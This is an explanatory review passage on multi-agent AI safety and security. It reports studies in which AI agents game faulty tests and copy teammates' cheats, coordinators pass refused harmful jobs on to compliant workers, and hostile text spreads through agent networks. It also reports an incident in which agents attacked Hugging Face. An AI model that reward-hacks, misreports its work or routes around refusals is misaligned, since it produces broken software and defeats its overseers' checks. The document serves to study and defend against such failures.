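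*SoK* (Yang, Xu and colleagues, 2026), a review of 197 works, analyses paths of this kind. It uses "principal" for each participating agent rather than for the person the agent works for, and studies what crosses the boundaries between agents. In one experiment it discusses, text from outside passed through trusted agents to an agent that could run code or send email, and every step looked valid by itself. The damage an agent can do therefore depends on its reachable authority, which includes both its own permissions and what it can get other agents to do.

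A successful attack on a group of agents doesn't prove that the group made the harm worse, since a single agent with web access and the company's account might have paid the same deposit. To find out, researchers have to try the attack on a single agent too. Yang and colleagues found 21 evaluations of attacks that could also work on a single agent, but only six made the comparison. Other failures require a group, such as two agents secretly coordinating their votes. For these, researchers can keep the group and vary the connections between its members, which 12 of 36 evaluations did in some form.

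A hostile message can also spread widely. *Open Challenges* cites an experiment by Gu and colleagues in which one manipulated image could affect up to a million agents, and the number of steps needed grew only logarithmically with the number of agents. For example, if the number of affected agents doubles at each step, it passes a million after 20 steps.

Suppose every agent sends its messages to six others that haven't yet seen the hostile text, and the text compromises 20% of the agents that read it. Each compromised agent compromises 6 × 0.2 = 1.2 more on average, so the number of compromised agents grows. If the text compromises only 10% of its readers, the average is 0.6 and the spread dies out. An agent that resists four out of five attacks may seem fairly robust when tested alone, but a network of such agents could not contain this text.

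### Which arrangements did better

Hagag, Anderson and colleagues (2026), in *Architecture Matters for Multi-Agent Security*, compared 13 arrangements of agents. They gave groups of agents the harmful user requests from three tests designed for single agents. In some groups, a coordinator divided the work among specialists, each with only some of the tools. In a chain, each agent passed its result to the next. In a mesh, the agents communicated directly and could all see the whole task.

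The table shows the share of harmful tasks that agents based on GPT-4o completed.

| Arrangement | Web browser | Writing code | Desktop computer |
|---|---|---|---|
| One agent | 10.0% | 9.4% | 4.5% |
| Coordinator and one worker | 5.0% | 14.4% | 2.3% |
| Coordinator and two specialists | 38.0% | 25.6% | 4.5% |
| Coordinator and four specialists | 31.0% | 17.5% | 9.1% |
| Chain of four specialists | 16.0% | 42.5% | 15.9% |
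| Mesh of four specialists | 7.0% | 20.6% | 13.6% |

In the browser test, specialists under a coordinator did worst, probably because each received only small instructions such as "click this button" and could not see the overall goal. Members of the mesh could see the harmful goal and refuse. In the coding test, the chain did worst. Its agents designed, wrote, reviewed and tested the code in turn, so a harmful request may have looked like an ordinary specification to the later ones. The desktop results are less certain because that test had only 44 harmful tasks, of which the single agent completed two and the chain seven.

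Ordinary performance tests would not have revealed the problem. Four specialists under a coordinator completed 97.6% of harmless browser tasks, compared with 92.9% for the single agent and 81.0% for the mesh. When the mesh's members shared a full memory, they completed 97.6% of the harmless tasks and still only 8.0% of the harmful ones. On the desktop, however, shared memory raised the share of harmful tasks the mesh completed from 13.6% to 18.2%.

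The choice of model can matter more than how the agents are arranged. GPT-5.4 completed at most 3% of the harmful browser tasks in any arrangement and none of the coding ones. Qwen3-VL completed 9% of the browser tasks as a single agent and 40% as two specialists. All these figures come from tests with a malicious user, so they measure how well a group recognises a harmful request, not how far hostile text from a website would spread.

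*Exposing Weak Links in Multi-Agent Systems under Adversarial Prompting* (Arora, Joel and colleagues, 2025) tested five designs built with widely used software, also with GPT-4o. Three of the designs have a coordinator and two don't. Three of the four tests contain harmful requests, and the fourth adds malicious instructions to a harmless request. The table again shows the share of harmful tasks completed.

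| Design | Running code | Web tasks | Using tools | Added instructions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One agent | 62.5% | 46.0% | 57.3% | 81.5% |
| Magentic-One, with coordinator | 83.7% | 33.6% | 29.0% | 92.5% |
| LangGraph, with coordinator | 52.8% | 16.8% | 19.0% | 75.6% |
| OpenAI Agents, with coordinator | 69.8% | No result | Unclear | 70.7% |
| Swarm, no coordinator | 73.0% | 15.9% | 65.9% | 99.0% |
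| LangGraph, no coordinator | 24.5% | 17.6% | 27.6% | 84.0% |

The entry marked "unclear" belongs to a set of published figures that add up to more than 100%.

These results show that groups aren't always less safe than a single agent. LangGraph with a coordinator did better than the single agent on all four tests, and every group with a result did better on web tasks. The percentages in the two tables aren't comparable, because the tests contain different tasks. Yang and colleagues similarly warn that different studies calculate "attack success rate" from different events.

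Arora and colleagues also examined cases where refusals failed. In one run, Magentic-One's coordinator recognised a malicious request, but a worker that saw only part of the task carried it out. In a LangGraph run, one worker refused, and the coordinator passed the job to another that accepted. Stopping the whole job after any refusal would have prevented both requests from succeeding, but it could also let one overcautious agent block legitimate work.

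### Cheating that spreads

These tests involved malicious users, but harm can also spread without them. Vaid (2026) studied one such harm in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*. Reward hacking means earning a passing score by exploiting a flaw in the grading. In 17 experiments, with plans and predictions fixed in advance, Vaid gave agents programming problems in which one test expected a wrong answer, so correct code failed. The instructions forbade agents to write code specially to satisfy the test and told them to report a problem they couldn't solve as specified.

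The experiments involved 20,111 agents, counting an agent again in each round. About 16,000 used OpenAI's gpt-5.6-luna. When agents using this model worked alone, 7% cheated. Vaid then put agents in teams that shared a record of their code. The record marked any code that passed the visible tests as accepted. Of the agents that saw a teammate's cheating code marked as accepted, 94% cheated, compared with 4% of those that saw only honest work.

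The agents in that experiment saw cheats that their teammates happened to produce, which may have been more common on problems where cheating was easy. Experiments with planted cheats give better evidence that seeing a cheat makes agents more likely to cheat. With no cheat in the record, 44% of gpt-5.6-luna agents cheated. When Vaid added one accepted cheat, 96% did. Other models reacted in the same way: GPT-4.1's cheating rate was 9% without the planted cheat and 86% with it, while gpt-5.6-terra's rose from 17% to 58%.

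The starting figure of 44% is much higher than the 7% for agents working alone. One sentence in their instructions probably explains most of the difference. Agents with an empty record cheated in 30 of 68 cases when told that code passing the visible tests would count as accepted, but in only 4 of 68 without that sentence. The rise from 7% to 94% therefore combines the effect of a badly chosen instruction with that of a teammate's example.

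Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated, and it reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it saw an accepted cheat. But susceptibility may depend on the setting as well as the developer. Vaid notes that Hu, Ghahremani and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking as a Transmissible Strategy in Multi-Agent Coding Systems*, found Claude Opus 4.7 much more likely than GPT-5.5 to copy cheats from teammates' code. Hu and colleagues also found that agents based on small models could lead stronger ones to cheat, and that a system could start sending more of its tasks to the agents that cheated.

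A teammate's cheat may spread because it suggests that cheating is allowed or because it shows how to cheat. Vaid found evidence for both. When the record included a line about an audit that had reversed the acceptance and penalised the cheat's author, copying by gpt-5.6-luna fell from 96% to 68%. Permission therefore matters, but most agents still copied the method despite evidence that it was forbidden.

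Vaid also built 12 networks of 256 agents, each of which could see the code of six neighbours without any labels. One planted agent cheated in every round. The share of other agents that cheated rose from 11% to 30% over the next three rounds. Among agents with a cheating neighbour, 44% cheated, compared with 2% of the rest. On a second problem, no agents cheated.

In another experiment, cheating did carry over to a new problem within the same conversation. Of the agents that had seen a cheat accepted on the first problem, 70% cheated on the second, compared with 32% of those that started with an empty record. When a fresh agent took over with only the first agent's notes, the difference was smaller, at 39% against 32%.

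### Contagion without an opponent

Vaid's tasks were all programming problems with one faulty test, but cheating has also spread among agents working on mathematical proofs. The technology site tbreak describes a Google DeepMind experiment by Paglieri and colleagues in which such agents shared a library. They had solved 37 problems honestly when one agent found a way to fool the automatic grader. The group then got the other 34 past the grader in 27 minutes. About 24% of the agents warned their peers, complained or otherwise resisted, but they had no means of stopping the cheating.

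Bad behaviour also spread among OpenAI agents in a real incident that included an attack on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, suggests that training agents to work with peers may have taught them to copy peers even when the peers misbehave. The Cooperative AI Foundation's *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* is more cautious about how much the agents influenced one another. It says they probably found the message board they used only because they were already looking for ways to cheat, whereas Redwood thinks some may have found it by accident. If the foundation is right, the board partly brought together agents that would have misbehaved anyway, and Vaid's planted cheats are clearer evidence that bad behaviour spreads between agents.

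Cheating can spread from one agent to others even if the cheater doesn't recommend it. When Vaid had the cheater recommend its method in the team chat, 53 of 84 agents cheated, compared with 54 of 84 when the cheater said nothing. The agents seem to have been trying to pass the test, with incorrect software as a side effect. Under the workshop definition, this is a safety threat, although it passes from agent to agent like an attack. If an outsider planted the first cheat to ruin the software, it would be a security threat, but the record could look the same.

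*Open Challenges* similarly distinguishes between harm that follows a person's orders, harm that arises from what agents have learned, and mixtures of the two, because each needs a different remedy. A company can shut out an intruder who plants cheats, but agents that discover cheats by themselves need a better test or different training. In both cases, the company also has to stop other agents from copying the cheats already in the record.

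### Permissions and marks of origin

One defence is to give each agent only the permissions its task requires. If the manufacturer's payment agent could pay only approved suppliers, the fraudster's demand would fail even if all three agents believed it. The case for limiting permissions is strong in principle, but the two reviews and the two comparisons of architectures do not measure how much it reduces harm. *Open Challenges* reports that most deployed agents still use the credentials of a person or a service account, which also makes it hard to trace who did what.

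A group of agents can have too much power even when each agent is limited. In Hagag and colleagues' browser test, four specialist agents could each perform only one kind of action: opening pages, filling in forms, scrolling or clicking. Directed by a coordinator, they completed three times as many harmful tasks as a single agent with all the tools. Permissions therefore have to restrict what a request can achieve through the whole group.

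For the manufacturer, that requires knowing where a request came from. The software could mark text from the website and keep the mark on every summary and plan based on that text. The payment program would then block a marked order until a person approved it. But almost every purchase depends partly on outside information, so a strict rule could send nearly every order to a person for approval.

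Code should enforce the mark, because a model may ignore it. In one of Vaid's experiments, a header labelled the shared record as a description of what teammates had done, for information only. GPT-4.1 still cheated in 80% of cases, compared with 86% without the header. A note that the test was known to be faulty reduced cheating to 44%.

Yang and colleagues describe Maris, a system that checks messages and tool calls against fixed policies. It protects only traffic that passes through its checkpoints. An agent that rewrites a text can also remove the information a later check would need, which is how the fraudster's demand became an ordinary line in the manufacturer's plan.

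### Checks and warnings

A reviewer can catch a bad result without stopping its spread. Vaid used a second AI agent to review submissions, and it rejected 171 of 172 cheats. But the cheats stayed in the shared record, and 59 of the 172 agents that then saw one went on to cheat. Removing rejected work from the record might prevent this, but Vaid didn't test it. He recommends marking code as accepted only after it has passed hidden tests, which would at least prevent code from being accepted just because it passed a faulty visible test.

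Warnings from honest agents can work well if they come early. With one unlabelled cheat in the record, 61 of 80 agents cheated when there was no warning, 12 did after one warning, and 2 did after two. But once the system had marked the cheat as accepted, 82% still cheated after a warning. In the large networks, the cheating rate after three rounds was 12% with warnings and 30% without.

Adding checkers helps only if they make different mistakes. Suppose each of three reviewers misses 10% of bad results. If their mistakes are independent, all three will miss only 0.1% of bad results. If they share a model and a blind spot, all three could miss up to 10%. Yang and colleagues warn that agreement among agents with the same model or sources can make the evidence seem stronger than it is.

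Voting has a similar weakness. Classical methods for reaching agreement despite hostile members work only if fewer than a third of the members are hostile, so three out of seven is too many. An opponent who can add copies of his own agent to the group can exceed that limit. Of the 44 evaluations Yang and colleagues examined, 42 had a fixed membership and so could not test this attack.

Developers can also make agents more suspicious of messages. In *Multi-Agent Security Tax*, Peigné and colleagues (2025) simulated an attacker who controlled one agent and used it to corrupt others. They gave some agents general safety instructions and others false memories of having handled malicious messages safely. Both measures reduced the spread of corruption but tended to make the agents cooperate less well.

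Yang and colleagues point out that hostile text can survive in memories, plans and permissions after its source has gone. They found less research on repairing this damage than on preventing it. If the paint manufacturer blocks the fraudster's website, the planning agent's notes for next month's order may still include the deposit.

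## Designing and checking a system for both kinds of threat

Keeping a false deposit out of a purchase plan is easier than finding every copy of it afterwards, so designers look for threats before a system runs. They use one set of methods for hazards and another for opponents.

In hazard analysis, engineers list what can fail, how often and how badly. They may go through the system part by part and work out the effect of each failure, or work back from an accident and draw a fault tree of the combinations of faults that could cause it. In threat modelling, security specialists list possible attackers, what each would want and how they could get it. They often draw an attack tree, with the attacker's goal at the top and the ways of reaching it below. The two methods also produce different evidence, which Zhao lists as failure rates and coverage of known hazards for safety, and blocked attack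 routes and repaired weaknesses for security.

Suppose the paint manufacturer applies both methods to its buying agent.

| Part | What can fail, how often, how badly | Who would want what, by which route |
|---|---|---|
| Solvent licence | It expires unnoticed once in five years, and the factory loses 20,000 euros | An unlicensed firm wants solvent, and steals the agent's private key to pass the licence off as its own |
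| Supplier's account number | A clerk mistypes it twice a year, and each correction costs 300 euros | A fraudster wants the deposit, and sends a notice of "new" bank details |
| Price limit | A software fault sends it as the opening offer once in ten years, and the manufacturer overpays by 10,000 euros | A supplier wants to know it, and asks for the bank's statement on a pretext |

Multiplying frequency by loss gives 4,000 euros a year for the licence, 1,000 for the price limit and 600 for the account number, so a reminder to renew the licence should come first. The same calculation is unreliable for the right-hand column, because opponents choose how to attack after seeing the defences.

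A remedy for a hazard may do nothing about an opponent who causes the same loss. If the clerk must type every account number twice, the software will catch most typing errors, but it will accept the fraudster's number, which the clerk copies correctly both times. Confirming the account number by calling the supplier at a phone number from an earlier contract would catch both the errors and the fraud.

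### Secure Tropos

Beydoun, Low and colleagues (2009) point out in *A Security-Aware Metamodel for Multi-Agent Systems (MAS)* that developers often consider security only after finishing a design, and then have to fit protection into a structure that leaves no room for it. They describe Secure Tropos as the first methodology to address security during the development of a multiagent system. Secure Tropos extends Tropos, in which designers model a system as actors who have goals and depend on one another to reach them.

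*Enhancing secure Tropos to effectively deal with security requirements* (Mouratidis and Giorgini, 2009), a chapter of the workshop volume, applies it to software for assessing the care of older people. A social worker depends on a nurse for information about a patient, but the nurse may share it only with the patient's consent. The designers record this condition as a "security constraint" on the nurse. The constraint also applies to the software when it takes over the nurse's part.

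The designers then look for ways to satisfy each constraint and compare the side effects. They could keep the data private by blocking access or by allowing it only from one central computer, but that would make the system so awkward that nobody would use it. Instead, they combine several measures, including checks on consent and identity, control of information flow, and encryption.

Next the designers choose between two architectures: a central server that other computers consult, or mobile agents, which are programs that travel from computer to computer with their code and data. Based on published comparisons, they give each option a weight between 0 and 1 for each of nine requirements, and the lowest weight becomes its overall score. The server gets 0.8 on seven requirements but 0.6 on backups and recovery, so it scores 0.6. Mobile agents get 0.8 on backups and recovery but 0.4 on information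 flow, so they score 0.4.

Mouratidis and Giorgini interpret the server's score as a 60% probability of satisfying the security requirements. If the weights are probabilities, 60% is the most that the chance of meeting all nine could be. If the requirements were independent, the chance would be

0.8⁷ × 0.6² ≈ 7.5%

and about 2.5% for mobile agents. The server still comes first, but its lead in the original scoring depends on a single judgement. If the designers had given mobile agents 0.6 on information flow, the two would have tied.

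The method produces a design in which developers can trace every security measure to a constraint and an actor. Mouratidis and Giorgini add standard design patterns and a stage in which developers test the design against imagined attacks. The model covers some hazards, since backups protect against disk failure as well as sabotage, but it includes no estimate of how often disks fail. It also leaves out any constraint that nobody thought to state. A dependency counts as secure once both parties agree to its constraint, which does little to stop a nurse who agrees and then sells the records. The method has since developed, and OMiLAB's *Secure Tropos* lists threats and security mechanisms among its basic concepts.

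### A guardian for medical agents

Designers can't write constraints in advance for every treatment a medical agent might propose. In *A Guardian Agent Approach to Safety in Medical Multi-agent Systems*, Modgil and Fox therefore add a specialised agent that reasons about safety while the others work and exchanges arguments with them to make sure their actions are safe.

Suppose a treatment agent proposes aspirin to prevent a blood clot. The guardian objects that the patient has had a stomach ulcer and aspirin could make it bleed. The treatment agent replies that it will add a drug to protect the stomach. In the theory of argumentation that Modgil and Fox draw on, an argument stands if other accepted arguments defeat every objection to it. The revised plan therefore stands, unless the guardian objects to the second drug.

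In *Towards a canonical framework for designing agents to support healthcare organisations*, Fox, Glasspool and colleagues (2006) prefer arguments to calculations of expected benefit because doctors rarely have statistics for every combination of patient characteristics, but often have reasons for or against a treatment. Their agents propose options, collect arguments for and against each, and weigh them.

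One of their examples is CARREL, a system under development in Spain for organ transplants. Experts at the donor's hospital normally decide alone whether an organ is usable, and some organs that another hospital could have used go to waste. In CARREL, an agent for the donor's hospital can argue that an organ is unusable, agents for possible recipients can argue that it would suit their patients, and a mediator agent evaluates the arguments.

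A guardian needs the other agents' proposals, facts about the patient and a store of medical knowledge. It returns objections and, if the discussion goes well, a safer plan. But if the patient's record doesn't mention the ulcer, nobody will raise it. An agent that lies about the record can also win the argument, because the guardian's conclusions depend on the facts it is given.

Modgil and Fox describe a scenario and the theory behind it, not a trial. Fox and colleagues had tried versions of their general agent design on two medical scenarios with a few agents each, and called their conclusions provisional. *Tiered Agentic Oversight* (2025) tests a system in which language-model agents check medical cases in several tiers. The tiers absorbed at most 24% of individual agents' errors and let the rest through. In a user study, a physician acting as the highest tier raised the accuracy of triage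 (sorting patients by urgency) from 40% to 60%.

Catching honest errors is a different problem from resisting a team member that intends harm. *MedSentry* (Chen, Zhen and colleagues, 2025) examines the threat from malicious agents in medical teams of language-model agents. *GUARDIAN* (Zhou, Wang and Yang, 2025) proposes a single monitor for both problems, which tracks how errors spread through a group, whether an agent invented them or somebody injected them.

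### Computing the chance that a property fails

A guardian judges proposals as they arrive. Before the real system runs, a program called a model checker can examine every state that a model of the system can reach to determine whether a stated property holds. If the model includes chance, the checker can compute the probability that the property holds.

Ballarini, Fisher and Wooldridge, in *Uncertain Agent Verification through Probabilistic Model-Checking*, use this method on a buyer and a seller who take turns to make offers until a deadline. If the buyer starts at 0 and will pay at most 1,100, its offer at turn t of T is

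1,100 × (t/T)^(1/β)

where β determines how soon it gives ground. Halfway to the deadline, the buyer offers 550 if β is 1, only 34 if β is 0.2, and 958 if β is 5.

Each side may accept an offer before it has to. In one version of the model, the seller accepts an offer of x with probability (x − 100)/1,000, and always accepts once the offer is at least as good as its own next demand. Suppose the buyer has time for three offers and refuses all the seller's demands, which stay above 700.

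| Buyer's offer | Chance that the seller accepts it | Chance that the deal closes at this price |
|---|---|---|
| 300 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| 500 | 0.4 | 0.8 × 0.4 = 0.32 |
| 700 | 0.6 | 0.8 × 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.288 |

The talks fail with the remaining probability, 0.192. If the manufacturer wants them to fail at most 10% of the time, these offers don't meet that requirement.

PRISM, the model checker that Ballarini and colleagues used, does the same for a model with many more states. The user writes a query such as

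P=? (true U (agreement ∧ price = x))

which requests the probability of eventually reaching an agreement at price x. By repeating the query for every price or every turn, they obtained the full range of possible outcomes and could compare bargaining styles.

PRISM accepts only a finite number of states and whole-number values, so Ballarini and colleagues replaced each curve of offers with two straight lines. They also built the model by hand because no tool could automatically translate an agent's program into PRISM's language. If they made a mistake, a result that was correct for the model would be wrong for the agent. Dennis, Fisher and Webster, in *Two-Stage Agent Program Verification*, later extended a checker for agent programs to export models to PRISM. *Verification and External Parameter Inference* (2025) addresses another limit with a way to analyse interdependent models of different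 types together.

The bargaining model also treats the seller's refusals as random. A seller who has learned that the buyer always goes up to 700 will wait, and the buyer loses its 52% chance of buying for 500 or less. To allow for this, the modeller can use a stochastic game, in which the seller makes choices to pursue its own goal and some events are still random. Probabilistic model checkers can analyse such games, but the analysis covers only the moves the modeller has thought of.

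Somebody also has to decide which properties to check. At a 2019 Schloss Dagstuhl seminar of 26 researchers, *Engineering Reliable Multiagent Systems*, one group suggested starting from the licences, skills and laws that apply to people who do the same job. Another group asked what it means for several agents to be "collectively reliable", and left the question open. For example, two buying agents may each stay within a 50,000-euro budget but together spend more than the company has.

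### When safety and security conflict

A door that unlocks when the fire alarm sounds lets staff out, but it also lets in a thief, who can set off the alarm himself. Keeping the door locked during a fire would protect the stock but trap the staff. A door that opens freely from the inside and stays locked from the outside removes most of the conflict, although a thief who hid in the building can still walk out.

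The paint manufacturer must similarly decide what its buying agent should do when it can't reach the service that lists cancelled credentials. If the agent keeps buying without the check, the factory gets its solvent, but a fraudster with a cancelled credential has a reason to crash the service. If the agent stops buying, a rival can halt the factory's purchases by crashing the same service. The manufacturer could let the agent place only small orders with suppliers it already knows, which would limit the damage in both cases.

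Features that help engineers repair faults can also help intruders. Zhao names remote diagnostic connections, emergency maintenance passwords and links for software updates. Security measures can also interfere with safety. A control panel that locks after three wrong passwords to stop people from guessing will also lock out an engineer who mistypes the password three times while trying to close a valve in an emergency.

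An attack can also invalidate the calculation behind a safety claim. Suppose the manufacturer's solvent tank has two level sensors, and either can stop the pump when the tank is full. Each sensor fails on 1 filling in 1,000. If the failures are independent, both fail on

1/1,000 × 1/1,000 = 1 filling in 1,000,000

But if both sensors are on the same network, an attacker who gets into it can disable them together. If that happens on 1 filling in 10,000, the chance of losing both is about 101 in a million, a hundred times the original figure. A third sensor on the same network would reduce the chance of all three failing independently to 1 in a billion, but the total chance of losing all three would still be about 1 in 10,000. A mechanical float switch with no network connection would help far more, even if it failed more often than the sensors.

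Engineers already allow for some shared causes of failure, such as a bad batch of sensors or a power cut. It is harder to estimate from past data how often attacks will happen, because an attacker can choose when to act.

Zhao gives a similar example of a self-driving car whose developers argue that they have a countermeasure for every dangerous situation they identified. An attacker then bypasses the signature check on software updates and installs an update that changes how the car interprets its sensors. The developers' list may be complete, but their conclusion is still false. Reviewers who treat this only as a gap in the hazard analysis may re-examine the list and never request evidence about the signature check.

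### One analysis or two

Some methods merge the two analyses. STPA-Sec extends a hazard analysis method called System-Theoretic Process Analysis. Analysts draw a diagram of what controls what, and work out when each command would cause harm if it were missing, wrong, badly timed or applied for too long. They then look for causes, including deliberate interference. For the solvent tank, the danger is that no command stops the pump when the tank is full. The cause could be two broken sensors, a crashed controller or an intruder who blocks the signal. Analysts can find all three in one analysis without estimating how likely each is.

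Other analysts combine a fault tree and an attack tree in one diagram. The diagram shows which attacks can replace which faults, but calculating a probability for the whole tree requires a probability for each attack, and those probabilities change as attackers adapt.

In security-informed safety, an analyst keeps the safety argument as the framework and examines how attacks could affect it. The tank's safety argument includes the claim that the sensors fail independently, so the analyst would check whether an intruder could make them fail together. Zhao traces the approach to Robin Bloomfield and colleagues, whose slogan is "if it is not secure, it is not safe". Under British government guidance, a safety argument that ignores security is likewise incomplete. The approach is less suited to finding security threats that don't affect safety. An analyst who starts from the overflow may never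 consider the theft of the company's price limit, which endangers nobody.

Johnson (2020), in *Assuring Safety and Security*, keeps the two disciplines separate but has them exchange results at agreed points. Her Safety-Security Assurance Framework has a technical part with five steps:

1. The teams agree on goals, vocabulary and the points at which they will exchange information.
2. They model how each team works.
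3. They set out the argument that each team makes.
4. They link the documents and results that affect one another.
5. They update the links when something changes.

For the solvent tank, the safety team would share its assumption that the sensors fail independently, and the security team would reply that both sensors are on the same network. Neither team has to learn the other's methods, but each has to know which of its assumptions the other needs to see. If the safety team thinks independence is too obvious to write down, the exchange won't reveal the problem. A second part of the framework therefore deals with people and organisations, including unclear responsibilities and poor procedures for accepting risk.

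The evidence for the framework is modest. Johnson applied parts of it in case studies that included insulin pumps, railway signalling and the British nuclear regulator's separate principles for safety and security. She describes the evaluation as partial and concludes that the framework has "some utility" for modelling the links between safety and security and finding organisational gaps. Case studies can reveal links that engineers had missed, but they can't show whether a plant that uses the framework has fewer accidents than one that merges its analyses. Research on how safety and security interact is growing quickly, according to a review that Zhao cites, but most of it concerns the effect of security on safety, and models that cover both directions are still lacking.

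For a small system with one design team, a merged method such as STPA-Sec seems simpler, because there is no second team to exchange results with. A chemical plant or a hospital usually already has separate specialists, regulators and certificates for safety and security, which favours keeping the analyses separate and exchanging results. The teams then have to keep exchanging results for as long as the system runs. The security team may want to install a software patch within days, while the safety team may need months to retest the controller. If a technician later connects the float switch to the network so that staff can read it from the office, both teams have to redo their work on the tank.
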